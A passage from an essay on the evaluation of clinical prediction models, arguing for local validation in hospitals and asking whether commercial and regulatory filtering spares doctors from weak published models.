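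A hospital can avoid many of these problems by testing the model on its own patients. The result doesn't depend on what the authors chose to report, and researchers at Michigan didn't need Epic's code to find that its sepsis model performed badly there. Good results elsewhere can't replace this test, because a model's performance depends on where and when people use it. Collins and colleagues therefore write, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model".

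Local tests require many patients, however. Andaur Navarro and colleagues considered an external validation too small if fewer than 100 patients had the outcome. To reach 100, a hospital needs records for about 1,400 patients if 7% have the outcome, as with sepsis at Michigan, or 10,000 if 1% have it. A large hospital may already have those records, but a small one may not. Either would have to choose a few models to test, and papers are still useful for making that choice. Such a test also measures only accuracy, not whether patients do better.

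### Whether hospitals choose models from journals

One objection is that doctors seldom choose models from journals. Companies decide what to develop, regulators decide what companies may sell, and hospital committees decide what to buy. If these filters work, doctors don't have to read the bad papers, so the number of them makes little difference.

The objection is right that much of the AI that reaches patients comes through companies. Epic's sepsis model came with the hospitals' software, and the mammography programs were also commercial products. A committee choosing between three products doesn't have to sort through a thousand papers. If earlier filtering means that one product in three is sound, applying the same check as before, which passes 90% of sound models and 30% of unsound ones, would raise the share of sound products to 60% among those that pass.

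But the earlier filters may not work that well. Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models as "largely unregulated and non-standardised". In the United States, most AI devices reach the market without a trial, and hospitals failed to screen out Epic's original sepsis model. If a company keeps its model secret, a committee cannot answer most of the PROBAST+AI questions about how the company developed it. The committee can still run a local test, but only if the hospital has the staff and the contract allows it.

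The objection is weakest for risk scores that doctors can calculate themselves. Authors can publish a formula in a paper or an online calculator without involving a company or a hospital committee, as some who used the Kaggle stroke data did. The people who write clinical guidelines and systematic reviews often have to choose the good scores, and they do have to search the journals. Reviews can also spread weak models by citing them, as happened with the Kaggle data. So the many weak papers probably obscure sound risk scores more than they obscure commercial software. They may also hurt university teams that have a good model but no company behind them, since a published paper is often the main evidence these teams can offer a hospital.
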